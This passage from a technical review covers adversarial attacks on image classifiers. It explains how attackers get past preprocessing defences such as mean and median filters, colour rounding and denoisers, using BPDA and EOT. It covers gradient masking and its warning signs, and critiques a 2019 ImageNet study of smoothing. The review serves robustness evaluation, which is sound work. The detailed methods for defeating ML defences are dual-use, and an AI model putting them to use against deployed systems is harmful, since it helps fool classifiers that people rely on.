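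An attacker who includes the filter first calculates how each original pixel affects the final score. The filter spreads each pixel's value equally over that pixel and its two neighbours, so the pixel's effective weight is the average of three adjacent weights. For the first pixel that is $(-1 + 3 - 1)/3 = 1/3$, and for the second it is $(3 - 1 + 3)/3 = 5/3$. All six effective weights are positive, so the best attack darkens every pixel by 0.11. The effective weights still sum to 6, so the score falls by 0.66 and the classifier gets the image wrong.

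| Image | Score without filter | Score with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary attack | −0.72 | 1.04 |
| Attack that includes the filter | −0.06 | −0.06 |

The new perturbation is the same at every pixel, so averaging leaves it unchanged. The attacker can find it just by following the gradient. If the filter multiplies the image by a matrix $A$, the gradient of $f(Ax)$ with respect to the image is $A^\top \nabla f(Ax)$. For a symmetric mean filter, $A^\top$ does the same averaging as $A$, so the gradient the attacker follows is already smoothed.

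The filter does help in this example, raising the budget an attacker must exceed from 0.05 to 0.10. But the 0.10 limit cannot be inferred from the score of 1.04, and finding it requires an attack that includes the filter.

### Mean and median filters inside the attack

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested a 3×3 mean filter that other researchers had proposed as a defence. Against an attacker unaware of the filter, it removed 80% of low-confidence adversarial examples, those that only just cross the decision boundary. Even high-confidence examples needed three times the distortion to remain adversarial after filtering. But a 3×3 mean filter is a convolution, an operation the network already uses, so Carlini and Wagner treated the filter as the network's first layer and attacked the combined model. The average distortion needed was no greater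 than without the filter.

A median filter also has a usable gradient, although it isn't a convolution. Each output pixel copies the input pixel with the median value in its window. A small change to that input pixel changes the output by the same amount, and small changes to the others have no effect. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, wrote their own median filter for the software they were using, made it part of the model, and ran an untargeted Carlini-Wagner-type attack on the combined model. They sampled 100 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and dropped those the network already misclassified. Every attempt against a median filter succeeded. The table gives the average $L_2$ distortion, so a higher number means a harder attack.

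| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| 2×2 median | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| 3×3 median | 1.29 | – |
| 5×5 median | 0.61 | – |
| Colour depth cut to 1 bit (MNIST) or 3 bits (CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |

On CIFAR-10, the 2×2 median filter did not raise the distortion the attacker needed, although the same filter had restored more than 80% of Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ images on ImageNet when the attacker did not account for it. On MNIST, the 2×2 filter made the attack slightly harder and the 3×3 filter made it slightly easier, but these differences are small for a sample of at most 100 images. The 5×5 filter more than halved the distortion needed. He and colleagues do not explain this, but a window that wide probably erases much of a thin pen stroke, so the attacker has less to change.

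Reducing the colour depth raised the distortion, to more than four times the undefended figure on CIFAR-10, but this may be partly because the attack was cruder. Rounding has no usable gradient, so He and colleagues ran the optimiser on the network without the rounding step and checked after each step whether the rounded image fooled the network. They repeated this from several random starting points and kept the best result. Such a search gives only an upper limit on the distortion an attacker needs. On MNIST, the effect had almost disappeared by 3 bits, where the average distortion was 1.43.

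He and colleagues also attacked an early version of the feature-squeezing detector, which compares the network's answers on the original, rounded and filtered images. To evade it, an attacked image must produce nearly the same wrong answer in all three forms, and they achieved this for every image. On CIFAR-10 the average distortion was 0.601, lower than the 0.945 for rounding alone, which suggests that the latter figure was well above the true minimum. The attacked images had an average detection score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the clean images, where a higher score is more suspicious.

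### When the filter has no usable gradient: BPDA

Rounding to 1 bit turns both 0.47 and 0.48 into 0. The slope of this function is zero everywhere except where it jumps from 0 to 1, and there it is undefined. The gradient PGD uses is therefore zero, so PGD doesn't change the image.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in *Obfuscated Gradients*, gets around this problem by treating the two directions of the computation differently. The simplest version works for any filter whose output resembles its input, $h(x) \approx x$. If $h(x)$ is close to $x$, then its slope should on the whole be close to 1, the slope of the identity function. Each step of the attack goes as follows:

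1. Run the current image $\hat{x}$ through the real filter to get $h(\hat{x})$.
2. Run $h(\hat{x})$ through the network and compute the gradient of the loss at that filtered image.
3. Use this gradient as if it belonged to the unfiltered image $\hat{x}$.
4. Move $\hat{x}$ by one PGD step and project it back into the budget around the original image.

In symbols, the attacker uses

$$\nabla_x L(f(h(x)), y)\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_z L(f(z), y)\Big|_{z=h(\hat{x})}.$$

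Suppose a pixel starts at 0.47, with a budget of 0.05 and a step size of 0.01. The filter rounds it to 0, and the network's gradient at the rounded image is positive for this pixel, so BPDA raises the pixel to 0.48. The rounded image hasn't changed, so the gradient is the same and BPDA raises the pixel again. After four steps the pixel is at 0.51 and the filter rounds it to 1. A change of 0.04, less than the full budget, has moved the network's input at this pixel from 0 to 1, its whole range.

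The general version of BPDA replaces the identity with any differentiable function that resembles the hard-to-differentiate step. Athalye and colleagues used it against thermometer encoding, which is not a smoothing filter but illustrates the method. Thermometer encoding turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. In the backward pass, the attack replaces each abrupt switch from 0 to 1 with a ramp. BPDA reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031, compared with 50% under the attack that the encoding's inventors had designed.

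The forward pass must still use the real operation. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both directions, the attack was many times weaker against thermometer encoding and failed completely against another defence. BPDA tends to need more iterations than ordinary PGD, because each step is slightly wrong and the errors have to average out.

BPDA can also fail, as it does in the six-pixel example. If an attacker replaces the mean filter with the identity in the backward pass, the gradient is $w$, and the attack produces the same alternating pattern as before. After filtering, the score is 1.04. The attack fails because the identity doesn't account for how the filter changes a rapidly alternating pattern. The mean filter has a true gradient, so the attacker should use that instead. A failed attack that used a poor stand-in is weak evidence that a defence works.

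### When the filter makes random choices: EOT

A randomised defence crops, drops or replaces different pixels each time it runs, so the attacker's gradient changes too. A perturbation that works against one random draw may fail against the next.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) comes from work on physical objects. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) wanted to make objects that would fool a classifier from many angles, at different distances and in different light. They modelled these variations as random transformations $t$ of the image, drawn from a distribution $T$, and looked for a single perturbation that worked on average over $T$. The classifier labelled their 3D-printed turtle, which had an altered surface pattern, a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in 2.

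To attack a random defence, $T$ becomes the set of random choices that the defence can make. The attacker raises the average loss, $\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, L(f(t(x)), y)$, and relies on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, L(f(t(x)), y) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, \nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y).$$

At each PGD step, the attacker draws several new random versions of the defence, computes the gradient through each, and uses the average gradient to update the image. Suppose four draws give gradients of 0.04, −0.01, 0.03 and −0.02 for one pixel. Their average is 0.01, so the attacker raises the pixel. With only one of these draws, the attacker would have had a 50% chance of moving the pixel the wrong way.

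Randomness still makes attacks harder when the attacker uses EOT. In the turtle experiments, wider ranges of transformations generally needed larger perturbations. Guo and colleagues had argued in favour of their defences that an attacker has to fool the network over a whole distribution of possible images, which is harder than fooling it on one. They wrongly concluded that this would be hard enough. A separate body of theory addresses how much protection random noise can give in general.

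The two methods answer different problems, and an attacker may need neither or both.

| Defence | Usable gradient | Random | Attack that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter, median filter, guided denoiser | Yes | No | Ordinary attack through the filter |
| Colour rounding, JPEG compression | No | No | BPDA with the identity |
| Averaged random crops | Yes | Yes | EOT |
| Total variation minimisation, image quilting | No | Yes | BPDA and EOT |
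| Pixel deflection | No | Yes | BPDA |

### The defences that fell

Guo and colleagues had designed total variation minimisation and image quilting to withstand an informed attacker. Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the published results on another network, Inception v3, where the best of the five transformations kept accuracy above 60% against attacks computed without the transformation. The perturbations were about 1% of the image's $L_2$ norm, the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered. At that budget, the attack with BPDA and EOT reduced the strongest defence's accuracy to 0% and made the network output a randomly chosen wrong target label every time.

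Athalye and Carlini broke pixel deflection in much the same way a few months later, using PGD with BPDA for the step that swaps pixels. Their targeted attack succeeded on 97% of images, where success meant that the network gave the chosen label in at least nine of ten random runs.

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained a neural network to clean up attacked images before a fixed classifier sees them. An earlier version, trained to match the original image's pixels, left small errors that the classifier's layers amplified, so they trained the denoiser to match the classifier's internal values or final scores instead. With this denoiser, Inception v3 kept 75.2% accuracy at a budget of 4/255 and 69.2% at 16/255, compared with about 14% without it, and a version of the defence won the 2017 NIPS contest.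 Athalye and Carlini needed no new method to attack it, because the denoiser is an ordinary network with gradients throughout. They ran PGD through the denoiser and classifier together and reduced accuracy to 0% at 4/255, with 100% success at producing the labels they chose. They describe 4/255 as stricter than the limits in the original papers, but Liao and colleagues had tested it too. The drop from 75.2% to 0% comes partly from a stronger attack, since the earlier tests used FGSM and a four-step version of it, and partly from attacking through the denoiser, which the earlier attacks had left out.

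Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, attacked APE-GAN, a trained denoiser that uses a generative network to map attacked images back to clean ones. They included that network in the attack and succeeded on every image. The cleaning step increased the attacked images' average distance from the originals from 4.3 to 5.8.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

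A defence causes gradient masking when its gradients mislead or stall an attack even though adversarial examples still exist. Rounding, for example, gives PGD no useful gradient to follow, so the network has high accuracy in a test with PGD even though another attack can easily fool it.

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose inventors claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, which is gradient masking caused by the way a defence is built. Some had gradients that didn't exist or were wrong, some had random gradients, and some repeated a computation so many times that the gradient vanished or exploded. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Adversarial training was one of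 the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

They also listed five signs that a tester can look for:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack should be at least as strong, so it has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks, which don't use the network's gradients, do better than white-box attacks. More information should never hurt the attacker.
- Attacks with no limit on the size of the change fail to reach 100% success. An attacker who may replace the whole image can always fool the classifier.
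- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate. Every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one.

Thermometer encoding had shown the second sign in its inventors' results. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy against their white-box attack, but only 67% against adversarial examples made on a different network. BPDA later reduced its accuracy to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves alone.

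The six-pixel filter shows the last sign. When the attacker ignores the filter, the filtered score is $0.6 + 4\varepsilon$, so increasing the budget raises the classifier's confidence in the right answer. The filter has a usable gradient, but the attack doesn't use it. The signs can therefore come from a faulty test as well as a faulty defence, and a tester still has to find out which. Their absence proves little, since Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case.

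### What an attacker may know

Researchers had reasons for testing these defences against attackers who were unaware of the filter. Guo and colleagues pointed out that in most practical settings an attacker has no direct access to the model. Keeping the weights on a server does make an attacker's work harder. Liao and colleagues considered white-box attacks less likely in practice and put more weight on defending against black-box ones. They stated in a footnote that their "white-box" attacks left out the denoiser.

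But this argument supports only a test in which the attacker lacks the weights, not one in which the attacker has the classifier's weights but does not know about the filter. Anyone who obtains the weights of a deployed system has a fair chance of obtaining the preprocessing code too. Athalye and Carlini argue that even without the code, a serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place and try to get around it. In their view, even black-box attackers may know which defence is running and lack only its exact parameters.

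Testing against an attacker unaware of the defence became accepted partly through a misreading of Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study of detectors. They defined three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the defence, a limited-knowledge attacker knows how it works but lacks its trained parameters, and a perfect-knowledge attacker knows both. They included the zero-knowledge attacker only to show that some defences failed even against it, but later papers cited the study as a reason to test against no other attacker. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues wrote that Carlini and Wagner regretted not making their purpose explicit, and asked others to stop citing the study that way.

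*MagNet* (2017) describes a defence of the same name that leaves the classifier unchanged. It uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, to reject suspicious images and repair the rest. The defender trains several autoencoders and picks one at random. In the partial-knowledge case, which is the more serious one for the defence, the attacker knows the method and the classifier but not the autoencoders' weights. Carlini and Wagner trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the defender's 16, and searched for images that fooled all 32 at once. Those images also fooled the defender's system 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average distortion rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10, so the secret weights had some effect but did not stop the attack. Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone who claims security against partial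 knowledge test the claim by attacking a copy of the defence.

Kerckhoffs' principle allows a defender to keep a secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace. Carlini and colleagues add the condition that an attacker must not be able to extract the secret by querying the system. Random choices made afresh for every image meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to the network's output fails the second condition, because an attacker could find the vector by comparing the actual output with the expected one.

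*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) built a defence on this principle. It assumes an attacker who knows the algorithm, has the training data and can observe the classifier's outputs, but lacks a secret key. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) applies the idea to images, with a key that controls how the system transforms each one. Changing that key requires retraining the network, so this method does not help an operator who cannot retrain.

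The secret settings of a smoothing filter make a much weaker key. An operator can easily change the window size from 3×3 to 5×5, but only a handful of sizes leave the picture recognisable. An attacker can treat the unknown size as random and average the gradient over all of them, as in EOT. Image quilting has more that can be kept secret, because its result depends on a database of a million patches. Guo and colleagues told Athalye and colleagues that the defence might be stronger against an attacker without full information about the quilting process. That is plausible, but a tester could check it using the approach of the attack on MagNet, by building another database from similar photographs and attacking the quilting that uses it.

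The stricter standard has largely prevailed. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) calls white-box testing the most common way to evaluate adversarial robustness. The standard has also spread to work on text, where *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) assumes that attackers know the details of the detector and cites Kerckhoffs' principle as a reason.

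### Why a slow attack still counts

Defenders also argued that an informed attack would take too much computation. Xie and colleagues proposed a defence at ICLR 2018 that resizes each image at random and adds a random border. They tested it against an attack on a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, which left 32.8% accuracy on images that Inception v3 had originally classified correctly. They called an attack over many more random choices "computationally impossible" and said it might not converge. Athalye and colleagues showed that the attacker doesn't need to cover all the choices. The earlier attack had overfitted its perturbation to one fixed set, whereas EOT draws a fresh sample at each step. With a budget of 0.031, EOT reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten runs.

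PixelDefend, from the same conference, rebuilds each image with a generative model in a long chain of small computations. The paper ruled out an attack through the whole chain as impractical, partly because of the computation required and partly because the gradient would vanish on the way back. BPDA skips the chain on the backward pass. It reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 9% at a budget of 0.031, compared with the 46% reported in the paper.

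Both estimates of how long an attack would take assumed a particular method, and a faster one appeared within months. That is a practical reason to leave running time out of a measure of robustness. The reason in principle is that robust accuracy is meant to reflect whether a harmful image exists within the perturbation budget, and a slower search does not remove any such image. Athalye and colleagues argue that if two defences are otherwise equally robust, one that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. They also say that testers should not limit an attack to fewer than several thousand iterations. Carlini and colleagues ask testers to assume an "infinitely thorough" attacker who will take as long as the best attack requires.

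The amount of computation an attack needs does matter to real attackers, and cryptographers rely on attacks taking longer than anyone could wait. But these defences multiplied the attacker's work only by amounts that an ordinary research group could manage. They also add work for the operator, who has to run the defence on every image that arrives, whereas an attacker may need only one successful image and can spend hours on it.

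## The 2019 ImageNet study of smoothing strength

Before 2019, most papers on smoothing filters reported one or a few settings for each filter. In a NeurIPS workshop paper that year, Tang and colleagues varied the filter's strength, the attack's length and the choice of test images, and found that all three had a large effect on measured accuracy. Their attacks left out the filter, so the results do not show how well smoothing would withstand an attacker who knew about the filter. They are more useful as evidence of how defence-unaware tests behave, and how easily such tests can make a defence look stronger than it is.

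### Images, attacks and filters

The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 photographs. Tang and colleagues kept the 39,156 that a pretrained ResNet-152 network classified correctly, so accuracy with no attack and no filter was 100%. They attacked each image once and stored the result, so every filter was tested on the same attacked images.

The attacks, all untargeted, included PGD, DeepFool, Saliency Map, NewtonFool, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. All the paper's accuracy figures come from PGD attacks. The main tests ran PGD for 20 steps, the software's default, with budgets of 0.01 and 0.05.

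Tang and colleagues tried seven filters and kept four: anisotropic diffusion, modified curvature motion, the bilateral filter and the mean filter. The median filter, the Gaussian filter and non-local means scored 20% to 30% lower, and the paper gives no further results for them. The median filter's weak result fits the 2017 feature-squeezing tests, in which a 2×2 median filter restored only 28% of adversarial images made with the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD. The Gaussian filter's result is harder to explain, because the mean filter also averages neighbouring pixels, and modified curvature motion becomes a Gaussian filter when its parameter $k$ is close to zero. The tuning may have differed, but the paper does not discuss the gap.

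The study measured each filter's strength by the parameter that affected accuracy most. This was the number of iterations for anisotropic diffusion and modified curvature motion, the kernel size for the mean filter and the neighbourhood size for the bilateral filter. When a filter had several parameters, the study tuned them one at a time and kept the best value of each, which can miss a better combination. It tuned the filters on the same attacked images it used for scoring. With so many images and so few parameters, this probably inflated the scores only slightly, but tuning this way assumes that the operator knows in advance which attack is coming and how large its budget is.

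### Too little smoothing and too much

For each of the four filters, accuracy on the attacked images rose as smoothing became stronger, reached a peak and then fell. When anisotropic diffusion used the same number of iterations for all images, accuracy was 72.2% at a budget of 0.01 and 55.5% at 0.05.

A Gaussian filter illustrates why there is a peak. It shrinks a regular ripple of wavelength $\lambda$ pixels by a factor of about $\exp(-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2)$. Suppose the attack adds a ripple that repeats every two pixels, and the network recognises an animal partly by a fur texture that repeats every eight. With $\sigma = 1$, about 1% of the attacker's ripple remains, and the fur keeps 73% of its contrast. With $\sigma = 2$, the ripple is practically gone, but the fur keeps only 29%. Beyond a certain strength, more smoothing removes little more of the attack and mostly damages the image.

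Real perturbations contain many wavelengths, and the edge-preserving filters do not treat them all this simply. But the same trade-off should apply to any filter that removes detail, so testing a filter at only one strength can badly misrepresent it. If one filter is tested at its best strength and another at well above its own, comparing them mostly measures the difference in tuning.

### Longer attacks that did less damage

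Tang and colleagues then fixed each filter at its best strength and varied the number of PGD steps from 1 to 100. Accuracy without a filter kept falling until it settled at a low level, but with a filter it fell at first and then recovered as the number of steps increased. They called the recovery surprising, since researchers generally assumed that more steps made an attack stronger.

They explain the rise and fall in both experiments with a sketch of what they call a "detour". An attack moves an image out of the region where the network gives the right label. Smoothing takes the image back by a different route, which passes through that region and, if the smoothing continues, out of it again. When the amount of smoothing is fixed, the length of the attack determines where the smoothed image ends up, which they suggest could also produce the fall and recovery.

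The sketch fits the experiment that varied filter strength better than the one that varied attack length. PGD cannot keep moving an image further from the original, because no pixel value may change by more than the budget. Once many values have reached their limits, further steps mostly change which of them go up and which go down. The paper does not give the step size, so it is unclear how early in the 100 steps this happened.

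A rival explanation is that accuracy recovers because longer attacks transfer less well. An adversarial example transfers when it succeeds against a model other than the one it was made for. PGD attacked only the network, and the filter and network together form a different model. With more steps, PGD may fit the perturbation more closely to details of the undefended network that matter less after filtering.

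Experiments on other networks had already shown such an effect. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255 and tested the altered images on several networks. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified when they computed the attack on a version of ResNet-152.

| Attack | ResNet-152 itself | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 |
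|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 72.9 | 35.0 | 28.2 | 27.5 |
| Ten steps | 98.6 | 26.7 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 98.5 | 53.6 | 48.9 | 44.7 |

Ten steps did much better than one against ResNet-152 and worse against every other network. In a separate test with attacks made on Inception v3, success against other networks declined gradually as the number of steps rose from one to ten. Momentum largely prevented this. Instead of following only the latest gradient, the attack keeps a running total,

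$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\|_1},$$

and moves each pixel according to the sign of $g_{t+1}$. With $\mu = 1$, every earlier gradient counts as much as the newest one, so a feature that appears in a single gradient has less influence on the direction. Dong and colleagues argue that this helps the attack escape from spots where only the attacked network fails. They also mention a simpler possibility, that steadier directions produce changes with a larger $L_2$ size.

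Their attack always used the whole budget, because they set the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps. If Tang and colleagues used a small fixed step, a one-step attack would have changed the image very little. That could explain why accuracy in Tang and colleagues' tests fell at first. The early steps would still have been enlarging the perturbation, and the loss of transfer would have shown only later.

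Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) provide closer evidence, because they changed the image and kept the network the same, as a filter does. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, they printed attacked images, photographed them with a phone and classified the photographs. They measured a "destruction rate", the share of successful adversarial examples that the network classified correctly after the transformation. For randomly chosen images and a budget of 16/255, the rate was 12.5% for one-step examples, 40.4% for the basic iterative method and 72.2% for an attack that took repeated steps towards the least likely class. Blur, added noise and JPEG compression produced the same order and undid up to 80% or 90% of the iterative examples. The researchers suggested that iterative attacks rely on subtler changes, which are easier to destroy.

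Transfer does not always decline as an attack runs for more steps. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) did find a decline in models that combine sound and video, and momentum helped but did not stop it once the attack ran for long enough. But *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) found that success generally rose with more steps. One of its targeted attacks, made on ResNet-50 and tried on Inception v3, succeeded on 1.4% of images after 10 steps and 5.7% after 100, then stayed near that level up to 400.

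*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested targeted attacks on six commercial models that accept images and text. The average success rate rose from 69.5% at 100 steps to 85.5% at 300, then fell to 82.5% at 400 and rose to 84.5% at 500. Each model was tested on 100 image pairs, so the dip may be due to chance.

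Two experiments that Tang and colleagues did not run could separate the explanations. The easier one is to test a second network, such as Inception v3, on the unfiltered stored images from each attack length. The transfer explanation predicts that accuracy will recover there, whereas the detour sketch gives no reason for it to, because it is about smoothing. The other experiment is to keep the filter and its strength fixed but compute PGD through the filter for 1 to 100 steps. If the recovery came from poor transfer, it should disappear, because the attack would no longer have to carry over to a different model. If accuracy still recovered, that would suggest smoothing itself was responsible, provided the tester had ruled out a faulty attack.

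For now the transfer explanation looks more likely, because other researchers have measured the effect it relies on, including with blur. Their experiments are an imperfect match, since Dong and colleagues tested transfer with at most 40 steps, and Kurakin and colleagues used at most 20 in their tests with photographs and blur.

The recovery does not make the filter safer against a long attack, because an attacker with time for 100 steps can stop after 20. Anyone who tests a filter against several attack lengths should therefore judge it by its lowest accuracy, not by its accuracy at the largest number of steps. Athalye and colleagues had already listed a similar pattern, one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, as a warning sign of gradient masking. Here the test was probably at fault, because PGD was maximizing the loss of the wrong model.

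### Choosing test images to suit a filter

Accuracy also varied widely between ImageNet classes. When anisotropic diffusion was used against PGD, accuracy was below 20% in the worst class and almost 100% in the best. Other combinations of attack and filter gave a similar spread. Part of this spread is due to chance, because the validation set has only 50 images per class and the test used only those that ResNet-152 had classified correctly.

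Fan's doctoral dissertation, *Modeling Natural-Image Spaces for Single-Label Image Classification & Photo-Realistic Style Transfer* (2020), includes the study. Fan looked for properties that might explain why some classes did so much better, and two seemed plausible: how confident the network was on a class's clean images, and how much probability it still gave to the correct label after the attack. Neither correlated with accuracy by class.

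Given this spread, Tang and colleagues tested whether they could build a large test set on which a filter of their choice would do best, and found it easy. For each filter, they took the attacked images that it had restored to the correct label, sorted them by the network's confidence and kept more than 20,000 of those with the highest confidence. They then ran three filters on each set, using PGD attacks with a budget of 0.01.

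| Test images chosen to suit | Anisotropic diffusion | Bilateral filter | Mean filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anisotropic diffusion | 100% | 88.51% | 93.79% |
| Bilateral filter | 92.79% | 100% | 93.81% |
| Mean filter | 93.62% | 89.31% | 100% |

The first and second rows support opposite conclusions. Taken alone, the first row suggests that anisotropic diffusion was perfect and beat the bilateral filter by more than 11 points.

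The scores of 100% result from how Tang and colleagues chose the images. Anisotropic diffusion restored 72.2% of the 39,156 images, or about 28,300. Any 20,000 of those would give it a perfect score, because the filter had already succeeded on all of them. The same procedure would give 100% to any defence that restores at least 20,000 images, however many others it fails on.

The gap between filters could also arise if the filters were equally good. Suppose two filters each restore 70% of attacked images, and success with one is independent of success with the other. On the images that filter A restored, A scores 100% and B scores 70%. On the images that B restored, the scores are reversed. Each filter therefore appears 30 points better on the set of images it restored.

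The real gaps were smaller, between 6 and 12 points. Anisotropic diffusion scored 72.2% overall but about 93% on the sets chosen to suit the other two filters. The filters therefore tend to restore the same images, at least among images that the network classifies confidently after smoothing. This result is more useful than the perfect scores because it suggests that almost any reasonable kind of averaging can easily repair some attacked images.

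A large test set does not protect against biased selection. A random sample of 20,000 images would give nearly the same accuracy as the full set, but 20,000 selected images can give almost any accuracy. Selection is not always dishonest or even deliberate. Most papers on defences, including the 2019 study, drop images that the network misclassified before the attack. That changes the meaning of the score but, unlike dropping images according to how the defence performed on them, does not by design favour one filter over another.

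The choice of test images also affects the results. Kurakin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment with only the images that the network had confidently misclassified before printing. The destruction rate for the one-step attack at 16/255 fell from 12.5% to 5.1%, while the rate for the basic iterative method rose from 40.4% to 60.0%. Selecting images by the success of the attack is sensible for an attacker, and it widened the gap between the two attacks from 28 to 55 percentage points. With 102 images per test, some of that change could be chance.

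Tang and colleagues say their result may cast doubt on earlier work that used small or unpublished sets of images. They do not show that anyone selected images in this way, but their evidence supports the narrower point that readers cannot rule it out without knowing exactly which images a paper used and how its authors picked them.

### The best strength for each image

A setting that works well on average may be too weak for some images and too strong for others. To see how much this mattered, Tang and colleagues ran anisotropic diffusion on each attacked image for up to 30 iterations and checked the network's prediction after each one. They recorded the first iteration that gave a correct prediction, and called the image undefendable if none did.

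Counting every image that was classified correctly at one or more smoothing strengths raised accuracy from 72.2% to 83.6% at a budget of 0.01, and from 55.5% to 70.1% at 0.05. Tang and colleagues described these figures as upper bounds for a defence that sets its strength separately for each image. They left designing such a defence to future work.

Let $h_t$ be $t$ iterations of the filter, and let $c_i(t)$ be 1 if the network classifies attacked image $i$ correctly after $h_t$ and 0 if it does not. A fixed setting achieves at best the left side of

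$$\max_t \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i(t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_t c_i(t),$$

while the upper bound is the right side. The right side can never be lower, because it chooses the best $t$ for each image after seeing the results.

Computing $c_i(t)$ requires the correct label, which the operator is running the classifier to find. After 30 iterations, the operator has up to 30 answers and cannot tell which is right, but the bound counts the image as a success if any of them is.

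This way of counting can make even a useless method look good. Suppose a classifier makes 30 independent guesses about each image, and each guess has a 10% chance of being right. The chance that all 30 are wrong is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%, so the "upper bound" on accuracy is about 96%, even though the classifier's actual accuracy is 10%.

The outputs of a filter are far from independent, because an image looks almost the same after 12 iterations as after 11. The inflation in the 83.6% is therefore much smaller than in the example, but it can't be measured from the paper. One check would be to require the correct answer for several iterations in a row, which would exclude images that the network labels correctly only briefly between two different wrong answers.

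The bound is more reliable as a measure of failure. At every strength tried, 16.4% of the images were misclassified at a budget of 0.01, and 29.9% at 0.05. No rule for choosing a number of iterations between 1 and 30 could have corrected these errors, even against an attacker who knew nothing about the filter.

It is difficult to find a rule for when to stop smoothing that works without the label. The network's confidence is a poor guide, because an iterative attack can raise its confidence in a wrong answer to nearly 100% before any smoothing starts. A geometric rule could instead stop when the direction in which smoothing moves the image changes. Fan considers such rules hard to build because two directions in a very high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. For an image with 150,528 values, the angle between two random directions typically differs from 90 degrees by only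 about 0.15 degrees, so the angle barely distinguishes one unrelated direction from another. Working defences that adjust to each input came later and used other methods.

### Limits of the experiments

The study's most serious limitation is that it computed its attacks on the network alone, without the filter. Tang and colleagues conclude that smoothing helps against existing white-box untargeted attacks, but their results support this only for attacks that ignore the filter. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner had treated a 3×3 mean filter as the network's first layer and found that it gave no protection. All four filters in the 2019 study have usable gradients almost everywhere, so an attack through them would have needed no special technique. The study provides no evidence that the 72.2% figure would hold under such an attack.

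The storage format also makes the figures harder to interpret. Tang and colleagues saved the PGD images as JPEG files, because they reasoned that simple rounding could not undo such a strong attack, and kept the results of more delicate attacks at full precision. But JPEG also acts as a mild smoothing filter, because it splits the picture into small blocks, describes each as a sum of wave patterns and stores the finest patterns only roughly. Other groups had tested it as a defence, and Kurakin and colleagues found that it was among the operations that undid many iterative examples. Compression can also push some pixel values outside the attacker's budget.

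The unfiltered network still did badly on the attacked images, so if those figures came from the same files, JPEG compression alone did not undo most of the attacks. It may still have weakened them enough to make them easier for the filters to undo. The size of any such effect is unknown, and the paper does not give the compression quality. Saving the images in a lossless format such as PNG would have ruled out any effect of compression.

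Tang and colleagues also report little on clean images, and they do not say how the best settings affected accuracy without an attack. The best setting for attacked images may be too strong for everyday use. In the feature-squeezing tests, for instance, the wider median filter did better against the basic iterative method but worse on clean images. Clean results at each strength would also have shown how much of the decline past the peak came from lost detail.

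In the experiment on attack length, Tang and colleagues used all the images for shorter attacks but, to save computation, only a subset of 5,000 from step 50 onwards. Their graph has a visible bump at that point. They do not explain how they chose the 5,000, and in their own results accuracy depends strongly on the choice of images. Accuracy before step 50 is therefore not comparable with accuracy after it, and only a recovery within one of the two ranges is good evidence. Running the 5,000 images at every attack length would have taken little computation and removed the problem.

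The study used one network and reported accuracy for one kind of attack. The shape of the curves may well generalise, since all four filters produced it at both budgets. The exact smoothing strengths and percentages are less likely to carry over to other networks.

### Negative results and the assumption about noise

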